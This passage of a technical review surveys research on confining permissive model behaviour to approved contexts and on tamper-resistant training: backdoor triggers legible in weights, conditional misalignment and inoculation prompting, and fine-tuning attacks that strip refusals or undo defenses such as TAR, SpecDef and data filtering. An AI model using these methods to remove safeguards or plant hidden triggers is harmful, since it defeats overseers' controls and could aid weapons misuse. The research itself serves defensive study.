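The weights can also reveal part of the secret. A comment on *Password-locked models* held that even someone with the weights and the server's code could not tell whether a model was locked, whereas a check written into the code would be visible. More recent work on backdoors weakens that claim. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified one token of a trigger phrase from the weights of small fine-tuned models without running them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that flagged 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and none of 13 clean models.

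Neither result shows that a random ten-token key can be extracted from a model. Microsoft's scanner depends partly on the model reproducing its training examples, and *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, for one model, only 1 of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. However, a thief who can fine-tune the model has little need for the key.

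If the model runs in the power company's building, the secret has to be there too, because the local server must add it to each prompt. Trusted hardware could hide the secret and the weights from the company's administrators, but someone who broke that protection would get both.

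## Whether permissive behavior stays in the context it was trained for

A password lock can fail even when no one attacks it. Suppose the provider trains its model to answer exploit requests only when the system prompt names the power company's testing team. The model could learn to respond to any of the many features that distinguish the team's prompts from everyone else's, such as the team's name, a mention of security testing, or a conversation full of code. If it learns to respond to code, an ordinary programmer could get permissive answers without trying to.

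Researchers have studied such boundaries mostly to contain bad behavior that a model picks up in training. Their experiments still measure how often a behavior trained under one kind of prompt appears under others, which the provider needs to know.

### Emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This spread from narrow training to broadly bad behavior is called emergent misalignment. It was strongest when prompts resembled the training data. Dubiński and colleagues note that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when the prompts evoked programming.

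Permissive training is narrow too, and it rewards the model for answering requests that safety training taught it to refuse. If its effects spread in the same way, a model fine-tuned to write exploits for the power company might also give worse advice about medicine or money.

Inoculation prompting is a way to limit the spread of unwanted behavior beyond the context it was trained for. The developer explicitly asks for the behavior in the training prompt, then leaves that request out when people use the model. Because the request already explains the behavior, the model should associate the two instead of adopting the behavior everywhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that the technique reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and that Anthropic had begun using it to train Claude.

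The provider would use similar training for the opposite purpose. A developer who inoculates a model doesn't plan to use the prompt again, whereas the provider would send its prompt with every request from the power company. Both need the model not to show the behavior when the prompt is absent.

### Contexts that brought the behavior back

In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues tested whether three common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it. The remedies were mixing the bad training examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterward, and rewording the training prompts so that the bad behavior seemed acceptable. The researchers worked mainly with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and repeated some experiments on the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B.

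Researchers asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. Another AI judged the answers. They then asked the questions again with a cue that resembled the training data.

| Model and training data | Cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% normal recipes | A fishing or sea theme | 0% | 1.4%, 4.3% and 8.7% on three questions |
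| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat | An instruction to format the answer as program text | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, the same mixture | The same instruction | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | The same instruction | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | A statement that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

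Researchers called this pattern conditional misalignment, meaning that a model misbehaves when a prompt contains cues from its training context. The cues were ordinary, and the bad answers went well beyond the training examples. A model that had learned to poison seafood recipes gave harmful suggestions to someone bored on a fishing trip. Models trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when the prompt asked for code. Training on ordinary chats afterward helped much more than diluting the insecure code, but a 0.41% rate of bad answers would still mean about 4,100 per million such requests.

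The last row is closest to the provider's situation because the training data gave a legitimate reason for the behavior. Users in those examples asked for insecure code for reasons such as teaching secure programming. Betley and colleagues had found no broad misalignment in models trained on this data. They suggested that a legitimate request lets a model produce the code without taking on a malicious character.

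Dubiński and colleagues placed the eight questions inside a similar explanation about preparing class materials. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, averaged over seven training runs, with much higher rates on some questions. In one example, it answered a question about gender roles by claiming that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone did not cause the effect. GPT-4o, trained on the same examples as GPT-4.1, gave only 0.3% misaligned answers in the class setting and 0.4% in a programming template.

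The model behaved worse inside the context that its training had made acceptable, which is a different failure from leakage to the public. In the provider's case, the power company's own testers would get bad answers to unrelated questions.

Conditional misalignment also remained after inoculation prompting. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The fine-tuned model later gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one that asked for a direct and honest assistant. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

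In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, all to questions in a distinctive format, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler as their name in 31% of answers to questions in that format. Inoculation, which here meant training under a prompt about adopting an unexpected character, reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. When the researchers used that prompt again in testing, the rate rose to almost 100%. A prompt that only asked the model to be funny when roleplaying produced rates from 0% to 90%, depending on the training run. Even a prompt that forbade unexpected characters triggered the behavior.

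A different inoculation prompt gave a much sharper boundary. It asked for answers a well-known 20th-century person might have given, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back. Dubiński and colleagues caution that the two prompts illustrate a range of outcomes and don't establish which is typical. A provider therefore couldn't assume that a boundary it had measured for one prompt would hold after it reworded the prompt.

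Some training methods reduced misalignment. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, misalignment under the exact inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts no longer caused any. The same method helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Keeping the step-by-step reasoning in the training examples reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the exact prompt to 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning.

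### Why the usual tests missed it

The standard questions contain no reminder of the training data, so they measure only a model's general behavior. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts what the model does everywhere and teaches it to act differently when particular features appear. The remedies mostly undid the general shift, which is the part the standard questions could detect.

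Other tests were falsely reassuring too. After training on the 10,000 ordinary chats, GPT-4o scored about as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Averages can also hide the effect. On one question, misalignment was highest in models trained on a moderate share of insecure code and lower in those trained on a larger share.

Broader testing helps only if it includes the right contexts. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on chat-like prompts eliminated misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained when the model worked as an agent. Approved security work mostly involves using the model as an agent.

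An outside evaluator who doesn't know the training data would struggle to guess the cues. But the provider knows which prompts it used for the power company, so it could write harmless variations of them and check whether the model becomes more permissive for ordinary accounts.

### Teaching the model both sides of the boundary

In inoculation prompting, every training example contains the inoculation prompt, so none shows the model how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called stratified inoculation. The method pairs a small set of examples that lack the unwanted behavior with many different prompts that don't ask for it, and keeps the inoculation prompt on the remaining examples.

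The experiments covered models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in six setups. Each setup combined a trait worth keeping, such as answering in French, with an unwanted one, such as writing in capital letters. Only 5% of the original examples were clean, and the new method repeated those until they made up a quarter of the training data.

To measure leakage, the researchers used six families of system prompts that should not trigger the unwanted trait. These are the families for a model trained on reckless financial advice:

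| Family | What the system prompt contains |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | Nothing |
| Structure-matched | A similar sentence asking for thorough financial advice |
| Negated | An instruction not to give reckless financial advice |
| Keyword-sharing | The role of a driving instructor who warns against reckless maneuvers |
| Domain-adjacent | The role of a banker explaining investments |
| Irrelevant | The role of an astronomer |

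In each family, they scored how strongly the answers displayed the trait, from 0 to 100. The leakage score is the plain average:

leakage = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6.

It measures strength, so a score of 30 does not mean that 30% of answers were bad.

| Unwanted trait | Standard inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Training on clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering agreement | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
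| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Dymkiewicz and colleagues found less leakage with the stratified method in all 36 comparisons, covering every prompt family in every setup, and the difference was statistically clear in 33. In the three setups with harmful advice, leakage was highest with structure-matched prompts. But leakage also occurred when the prompt did not resemble the trigger. With stratified training, the average score was 19.9 with no system prompt and 22.9 across the other five families.

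Not all of that is leakage caused by training. Before any fine-tuning, the original models already scored 27.8 in the flattery setup and 22.9 in the medical setup under a standard prompt. The financial setup gives the clearest evidence that training caused leakage, because its original model scored only 8.0 and training on clean examples kept leakage at 3.9.

Stratified training also reduced emergent misalignment. Under a standard prompt, the rate of harmful answers to general questions fell from 28.5% to 12.6% in the financial setup, from 29.3% to 10.6% in the medical one, and from 11.0% to 2.1% in the sports one.

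The method depends heavily on correct labels. When 5% of the supposedly clean examples contained the unwanted trait, the average leakage score rose from 22.4 to 29.7, although these examples filled only about 60 of some 5,000 training positions. When half of the clean set was contaminated, the score reached 58.9. The opposite mistake, placing clean answers under the inoculation prompt, barely affected leakage. A few exploit-writing examples misfiled in the provider's ordinary programming data could therefore cause more leakage than many harmless examples in the power company's set.

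In one variant, the prompt also had to contain a secret password. Most altered spellings of the password worked no better than no password, but in the flattery setup, putting it in brackets raised the average score from 22.5 to 39.6, with a wide margin of error. The password also had some effect without the inoculation prompt. In the medical setup, the score was 97 with both, 32 with the inoculation prompt alone, and 55 with the password under an ordinary prompt.

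Conditional misalignment does not always appear. Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated one of the April experiments, in which Qwen3-32B learned to give false answers to trivia questions. With standard inoculation, only 3 of 721 answers were misaligned, which matched the low rate Dubiński and colleagues had reported for the same model and data.

### A boundary made from an invented token

Ordinary words may not confine permissive behavior well because they already have meanings and appear in many prompts. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) instead tested a "quarantine token", which they added to the model's vocabulary and which had no prior meaning.

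The researchers taught the 120-billion-parameter version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 what the quarantine token means during midtraining, a stage between original training and fine-tuning. They trained it on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that behave badly in quarantine mode and normally elsewhere. The documents explained that the mode helps researchers study unsafe behavior. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the quarantine token in every system prompt.

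With the token removed, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time. A model with the same fine-tuning that had never learned the token's meaning did so 49% of the time. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. Standard inoculation prompting, which needs no special documents, did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests.

The researchers then described the assistant as being in various modes, without ever using the token:

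| Mode named in the system prompt | Risky advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |

The ordinary word "quarantine" brought risky advice back to about the level of the model that had never learned the token's meaning. None of these prompts had any effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice, so the words alone did not cause the bad behavior.

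O'Brien and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to give risky advice. They tested these models with prompts that negated the quarantine instruction or replaced the token with English synonyms. Both kinds of prompt often still produced misaligned answers, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs and between two sets of questions. The researchers concluded that the boundary depended more on the token itself than on its meaning in the sentence. A provider's system prompt stating that a user does *not* have security clearance might therefore partly switch on the behavior it was meant to prevent.

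An unrelated feature of the training data also came to trigger the behavior. In one experiment, the training rewarded risky advice and obedience to detailed formatting instructions at the same time. Adding new formatting instructions to the test questions then increased misalignment, even without the token. This effect was much weaker with inoculation prompting. If all of the power company's training examples included a formal test plan, test plans might similarly trigger the permissive behavior, and anyone can write one.

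More training documents did not reliably help. In a separate series of models, the rate of risky advice without the token was 26% after 300 million tokens of documents and 38% after 1.8 billion. One possible reason is that models learn a described behavior more easily than the condition attached to it. The method also did not work consistently on a 30-billion-weight model and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. O'Brien and colleagues had tuned it for the 120-billion-weight model. They say they can't explain how the boundary forms.

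### Consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to different versions of a request. Gautam, Shah and colleagues applied it to three inoculated models with 8 to 32 billion parameters in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (June 2026). They collected 200 answers from each model without the inoculation prompt, then trained the model to give the same answers with the prompt restored.

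Before this step, the models trained on dangerous sports advice gave misaligned answers 28.9–40.4% of the time when the prompt returned. Afterward the rate was near zero, a relative reduction of 96–100%. The same amount of further training on ordinary instructions only partly reduced the rate, so extra training alone does not explain the result.

The effect extended to other wordings. Gautam and colleagues tried 17 prompts, including paraphrases of the inoculation prompt and indirect descriptions of a persona. For the sports models, misalignment was at most 3% on every paraphrased or indirect prompt. It was at most 4% for the medical models and 2% for the financial models on every prompt except the strongest, which openly asked for malice.

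The provider could not use this method as it stands, because it removes the behavior from the context that is supposed to trigger it. The power company's testers would get the same refusals as users of the public version. The provider might be able to adapt the method by leaving the real prompt alone and training the model to treat similar prompts as ordinary ones. Stratified inoculation does something close to this, but Gautam and colleagues did not test whether consistency training can better confine the behavior to its intended context while preserving it there.

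Their other experiments suggest that such a repair could have side effects. They trained a different model to stay calm when users repeatedly rejected its answers, then gave it biographical facts about people such as Hitler and Osama bin Laden. The training raised the model's average alignment score from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before a question, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when the facts came after.

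### What carries over to approved permissiveness

Most of these experiments use harmful traits as stand-ins, and a few use harmless ones such as capital letters. None of the four studies trained a model to do approved security work and then measured how often it did the same work for everyone else. OpenAI's published comparison of GPT-5.6-Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't measure this either, because it compares two separately tuned models rather than two contexts of one model. Dymkiewicz and colleagues describe a closer experiment, in which Lee and colleagues linked hazardous knowledge to a privileged token and trained models to answer hazardous questions only when the token was present.

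The stand-ins probably exaggerate the danger that permissive training will corrupt a model's general character. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that inoculation works less well when a model already associates the behavior strongly with malice, and writing an exploit for a verified team should have a weaker association with malice than imitating Hitler. But in the GPT-4.1 result with classroom requests, the legitimate purpose reduced the problem without eliminating it.

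The trained behavior itself doesn't seem to need malice to leak into other contexts. Writing in capital letters leaked under standard inoculation, and OpenAI's goblin metaphors leaked in ordinary training. A habit of answering exploit requests could spread in the same way, although the model's existing training to refuse such requests would work against it, and no comparable training opposed the goblin metaphors.

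SudoLM's lock on medical knowledge and the permission labels in Chain-of-Authorization gave much sharper boundaries, probably because both methods trained the model on the same kinds of requests with and without permission. Standard inoculation omits the examples without permission, and adding them improved the stratified method. But neither test included the innocent near matches that caused trouble here.

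It is also uncertain how these results apply to a large commercial model. Dubiński and colleagues used small fine-tuning runs and no reinforcement learning, and methods closer to commercial practice, such as training on a model's own answers with reasoning included, generally reduced the effect. But O'Brien and colleagues used reinforcement learning and still found permissive behavior outside the context it was trained for. Their tests consisted of single questions and answers, whereas a security agent may work through hundreds of steps and read large amounts of unfamiliar text, any of which might resemble the permissive context.

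A provider can avoid relying on a learned boundary by training a separate permissive model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6-Cyber. The public version never receives the extra training, so no prompt can activate it there. The provider would still have to keep the permissive model's answers out of the training data for later public versions. OpenAI's goblins spread through model outputs reused as training data, and the mislabeled examples in the stratified experiments suggest that even a few of the permissive model's answers could matter.

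## Tamper-resistant training and its limits

Even if the provider trains a separate permissive model, anyone who obtains the public version's weights can remove its refusals, as Lermen and colleagues cheaply did with Llama 2-Chat 70B. Researchers have therefore tried to build models that resist further training, so that a thief would need much more time, data or money to change them. This resistance doesn't protect the permissive model if its weights are stolen, because it has no refusals to remove.

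### Recovery time

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) measure tamper resistance as a recovery time. An adversary starts from a copy of the weights and trains the model on examples of the unwanted behavior. The loss measures how far the model's answers are from those examples. Training proceeds in updates, which are small adjustments to the weights based on a few examples each. The recovery time is the number of updates before the loss falls to a chosen threshold:

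τ(A) = the smallest t for which L(θₜ) ≤ ε,

where A is the attack, θₜ stands for the weights after t updates, L is the average loss and ε is the threshold. If the loss never gets that low, the recovery time is infinite.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which is set to 0 for safety and must be 1 for the unwanted behavior. The loss is half the square of the gap between the weight and 1, so it starts at 0.5, and the adversary wants to reduce it to 0.005. If each update closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the loss after t updates is 0.5 × 0.81ᵗ, and the adversary needs 22 updates. If each update closes half the remaining gap, the adversary needs only 4.

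The model is the same in both cases, so a claim that it resists 20 updates would be true for one attack and false for the other. To be a guarantee, a recovery time has to hold for the fastest attack available to the adversary:

guaranteed recovery time = the minimum of τ(A) over all attacks A considered.

Researchers often use a test score instead of the loss, or count tokens instead of updates, so results from different studies are hard to compare. Recovery time also leaves out the cost of collecting the training examples.

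### Defenses added to a finished model

Most defenses modify a model after its original training. Tamirisa and colleagues developed one such defense, TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The developer repeatedly runs a practice attack, checks how well it worked, and adjusts the model's pre-attack weights so that the same attack would work less well. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison in *Deep Ignorance* partly because it takes a lot of computing, and partly because earlier tests had found that it damaged the model's writing and other abilities.

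RepNoise pushes the activations that harmful text produces toward random noise, so that fine-tuning has less useful structure to build on. RMU, a widely used unlearning method, similarly steers the activations for restricted material toward a random direction and is designed to preserve the activations for everything else.

Unlearning has a poor record against fine-tuning. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have broken leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. An adversary might therefore be able to restore dangerous knowledge without having any dangerous material to train on.

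*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) observes that earlier work on these defenses is mainly meant to preserve refusals and general safety training. Preventing a model from learning a particular ability from new data is a separate problem that needs its own test.

### Independent tests

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test of refusals, covers 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers modified to resist tampering, including one with TAR. The adversary has a full copy of the weights and can choose from nine kinds of tampering. Two of these imitate an honest developer who adapts the model using harmless data.

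Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with different settings for each pairing of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing the answers were. A result counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack can appear to succeed while ruining the model. One attack made Qwen3-8B comply with harmful requests but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

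For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86–0.90. TAR lowered the highest harmfulness score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12, but the TAR version scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the original. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

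The researchers also applied seven defenses themselves to three models. Four barely changed the average harmfulness of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B after malicious attacks. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9% without preventing harmful answers. TAR helped slightly on one model and not at all on the other two. Preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights suggested that larger models are just as vulnerable.

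Some defenses worked better against a weaker adversary, who could make at most 64 updates with data that was only 2% harmful. A defense called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned its settings for this attack. Such a defense could help a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the provider can limit the number of updates and screen out most harmful examples. The provider can't impose either limit on someone who has stolen the weights.

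Hossain and colleagues cite an earlier review, which found that developers of defenses often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of updates, while the best result from outside testers was several hundred.

A comparison in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) suggests one reason for the gap. The researchers tested restricted knowledge instead of refusals. They fine-tuned defended models and counted the updates until each model answered more than 60% of the biology questions in WMDP correctly. They tried five update sizes, and the table gives average results for three.

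| Model | Smallest updates | Next larger size | Largest updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 |
| RepNoise | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 33 |
| RMU | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 23 |
| ELM, another unlearning method | 120 | 33 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without a defense | 93 | 30 | 10 |

With the largest updates, the TAR model answered more than 60% of the questions correctly after 66 updates. With the smallest, it still answered only 31% correctly after 510, so testing only those would have made TAR look very strong. Rosati, the lead author, also led the earlier work on RepNoise, so the comparison counts against one of Rosati's own methods.

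TAR slowed recovery at every setting, but the delay has little practical value. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an adversary who can run 100 updates almost certainly has the computing power, code and skill to run many more.

### Slowing training with SpecDef

The February paper also explains how a defense could slow fine-tuning by much more. The greater the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, the smaller each update must be to avoid overshooting. A defense could therefore increase the curvature until the updates are too small to have any effect.

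SpecDef, the researchers' own method, changes a model's weight matrices, the tables of numbers by which each layer multiplies its input, so that ordinary fine-tuning breaks the model. A matrix's singular values, together called its spectrum, measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a factor such as 10,000 and adds other layers that cancel the effect on the output, so the model gives the same answers as before.

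SpecDef with a factor of 10,000 made every fine-tuning run on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already undergone unlearning break down before the model regained its biology knowledge. Three more advanced training algorithms also failed once the factor was high enough. Scores on general tests changed by no more than one percentage point. Modifying ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds. However, SpecDef blocks all fine-tuning, so an honest customer couldn't adapt the model either.

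Rosati and colleagues then prove that an informed adversary can undo this kind of protection. Their argument has three premises:

1. Other ways of slowing fine-tuning are impractical or easy to defeat, so a defense that aims to slow it without limit has to increase the curvature of the loss.
2. In standard networks, only the weight matrices can increase the curvature without limit while leaving the model's answers unchanged.
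3. Anyone with the weights can reduce the largest singular value from M to its k-th root, again without changing the answers, if they accept a model about k times larger.

An adversary can therefore restore fast training with resources that grow in proportion to k. If the defender has raised the largest singular value to 1,000,000, the adversary can reduce it to 1,000 with a model twice as large, or to 100 with one three times as large. The defender gains little by choosing a larger value, because even squaring it, to a trillion, only doubles the k that the adversary needs.

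The researchers measured the extra computing resources an adversary needs to undo SpecDef on a small model with 360 million weights. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning removed the model's refusals within 10 updates. With SpecDef on every layer, the adversary had to make the protected model about 4 times larger to undo a factor of 100,000, 6 times larger for a million and 10 times larger for ten million. In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.3 gigabytes, and each update took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

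Many gaming computers have that much memory, so the defense would hardly protect a small model. For a frontier model that already fills a server, a tenfold increase would be a serious expense. Rosati and colleagues expect such costs to deter adversaries with little skill or money, but not a government that wants to develop weapons. They think SpecDef is more useful for preventing accidents, such as a developer unintentionally removing a model's refusals.

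Premise 2 depends on conditions that include limits on the size of the inputs and on how sharply the network's other components can respond. The researchers argue that common designs meet these conditions. Premise 1 limits the proof more, because it covers only defenses that make each training step less effective. A defense could instead leave the adversary with more to teach the model, which is the aim of data filtering.

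### Leaving the knowledge out

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To keep the models from learning things that might help someone make a biological weapon, they compiled a list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents on related subjects. Their strict filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8–9% of the total. For the last stage of training, a milder version removed only those documents that a small classifier also flagged, about 5%. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities.

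The researchers then acted as an adversary with a full copy of the weights and fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the restricted material, which took 10,000 updates and about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as the defenses added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly revived the restricted knowledge in models protected by circuit breaking, but did not change it in the filtered models.

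O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 updates a large number. They think the harder part for an adversary may be getting good training material. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should require rarer expertise. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into a dataset affects the result of training on it.

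Filtering can also fail without fine-tuning. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply much of what they lacked. Circuit breaking made models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. It also notes that nobody has directly tested whether a large model without background knowledge uses retrieved documents as well as an expert model does on complex tasks.

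This weakness could be useful to a provider that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a filtered model and connecting it to a database of restricted material only for trusted users. The provider could then give a vaccine laboratory access to virology documents without needing a second model. A thief who copied only the weights would not get the database.

Filtering suits virology better than hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxic language. Finding software flaws takes more than knowing a set of facts, and it overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

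Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a related field. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering.

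Those figures measure how much knowledge the filtering withheld, but not how hard that knowledge is to restore. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text and compared how many tokens each needed to match the unfiltered model. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as many as a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. The document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. That is a much smaller advantage over unlearning than O'Brien and colleagues had found with different models and tests.

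A developer can also use the removed documents to train against the knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered data and interrupted the training at regular intervals to make the models worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an adversary needed before each model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model:

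| Method, on a model with about 1 billion weights | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering followed by RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 2.09 million |

DETER took about 20 times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold for the smallest model, which had 113 million weights, so it may grow further in larger models. However, every method failed within the budget, and 2.09 million tokens is 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training.

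Document filtering failed after 0.10 million tokens here but withstood 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The models and subjects differ, but how each paper measured failure probably matters more. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it has to learn particular facts to answer O'Brien and colleagues' questions. Glarou and Jaggi's results also suggest that the measure matters. At the end of a longer attack, their billion-weight DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered model, even though it had caught up in predicting medical text well before then.

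### Whether missing knowledge is expensive to restore

The case for filtering as a lasting defense is that nobody can cheaply restore what a model never learned. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. Fine-tuning quickly revives suppressed knowledge because the knowledge is still in the weights.
2. A model trained on filtered data never acquired the restricted knowledge.
3. An adversary therefore has to teach that knowledge from the beginning, which takes much more training than reviving it.

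The results on unlearning support premise 1. Premise 2 holds only to the extent that the filter works, and models can learn from the small amounts of data it misses. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from short phrases in English documents.

Premise 3 is the weakest. A filtered model doesn't start from the beginning, because it already knows the language and the related science. In an experiment in the October paper, Rosati and colleagues taught a small language model to distinguish world news from business news. The model, which had no special preparation for the task, needed about 75 updates. The same network with random weights had not learned the task after 1,000 updates.

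The October paper also argues that premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2, because the information in a model does not determine how fast the model can learn. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input, either +1 or −1, by a single weight, and the right answer is the input itself. If the weight is 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. One update of the right size changes the weight to 1, and the model is then always right. So proving that the information is missing doesn't prove that recovery will take more than one update.

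Rosati and colleagues then tested the *Deep Ignorance* models. An adversary with a copy of a model's weights can rewrite them as different numbers that give the same outputs but respond differently to training. The researchers' method needed a single pass over some of the weights and no data or training. They rewrote the filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly. They fine-tuned each version on 1,172 of WMDP's biology questions, using 293 updates, and tested it on 100 others. They repeated this three times.

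| Model | Updates to reach 60% on the training questions (median) | Final score, training questions | Final score, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rewriting eliminated the filtered model's resistance on the training questions and closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap on new questions. The slowed model was originally trained on all the restricted material, yet it recovered more slowly than the ordinary filtered model, so slow recovery is not good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

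The experiment doesn't establish the stronger suggestion in the paper's introduction, that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once one accounts for how the weights are written. The filtered model still scored 6 points lower on new questions, although the size of that gap is uncertain with only 100 questions and three runs. The researchers also didn't try a faster version of the unfiltered model. An adversary could speed up both models, and the filtered one might then fall behind again.

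Some of the improvement may also come from learning how to take the test rather than from learning biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, about what the ordinary filtered model scored on new questions. For their own tests they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer choices alone, but the October experiment used the full set. The attack was also short and used one simple training algorithm. Rosati and colleagues note that other algorithms need their own analysis, and they did not repeat the 10,000 updates on scientific text that the filtered models had withstood.

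Their conclusion is more modest than their introduction. They present the result as a limit on what missing information can guarantee, and say that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack. A developer can't assume that recovery will take a long time just because it filtered the data, and has to test rewritten versions of the weights as well as different training settings. Glarou and Jaggi, writing in November, let their adversary choose the best learning rate and schedule for each model, but acknowledge that they did not test every way of modifying the weights.

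The objection also doesn't weaken filtering's protection against people who don't have the weights. Rewriting the weights requires a copy of them, so someone who can only send prompts still gets a model that lacks the knowledge, unless they supply it themselves. Even a thief who has the weights needs material to train the model on. The October experiment used a ready-made set of questions and answers.

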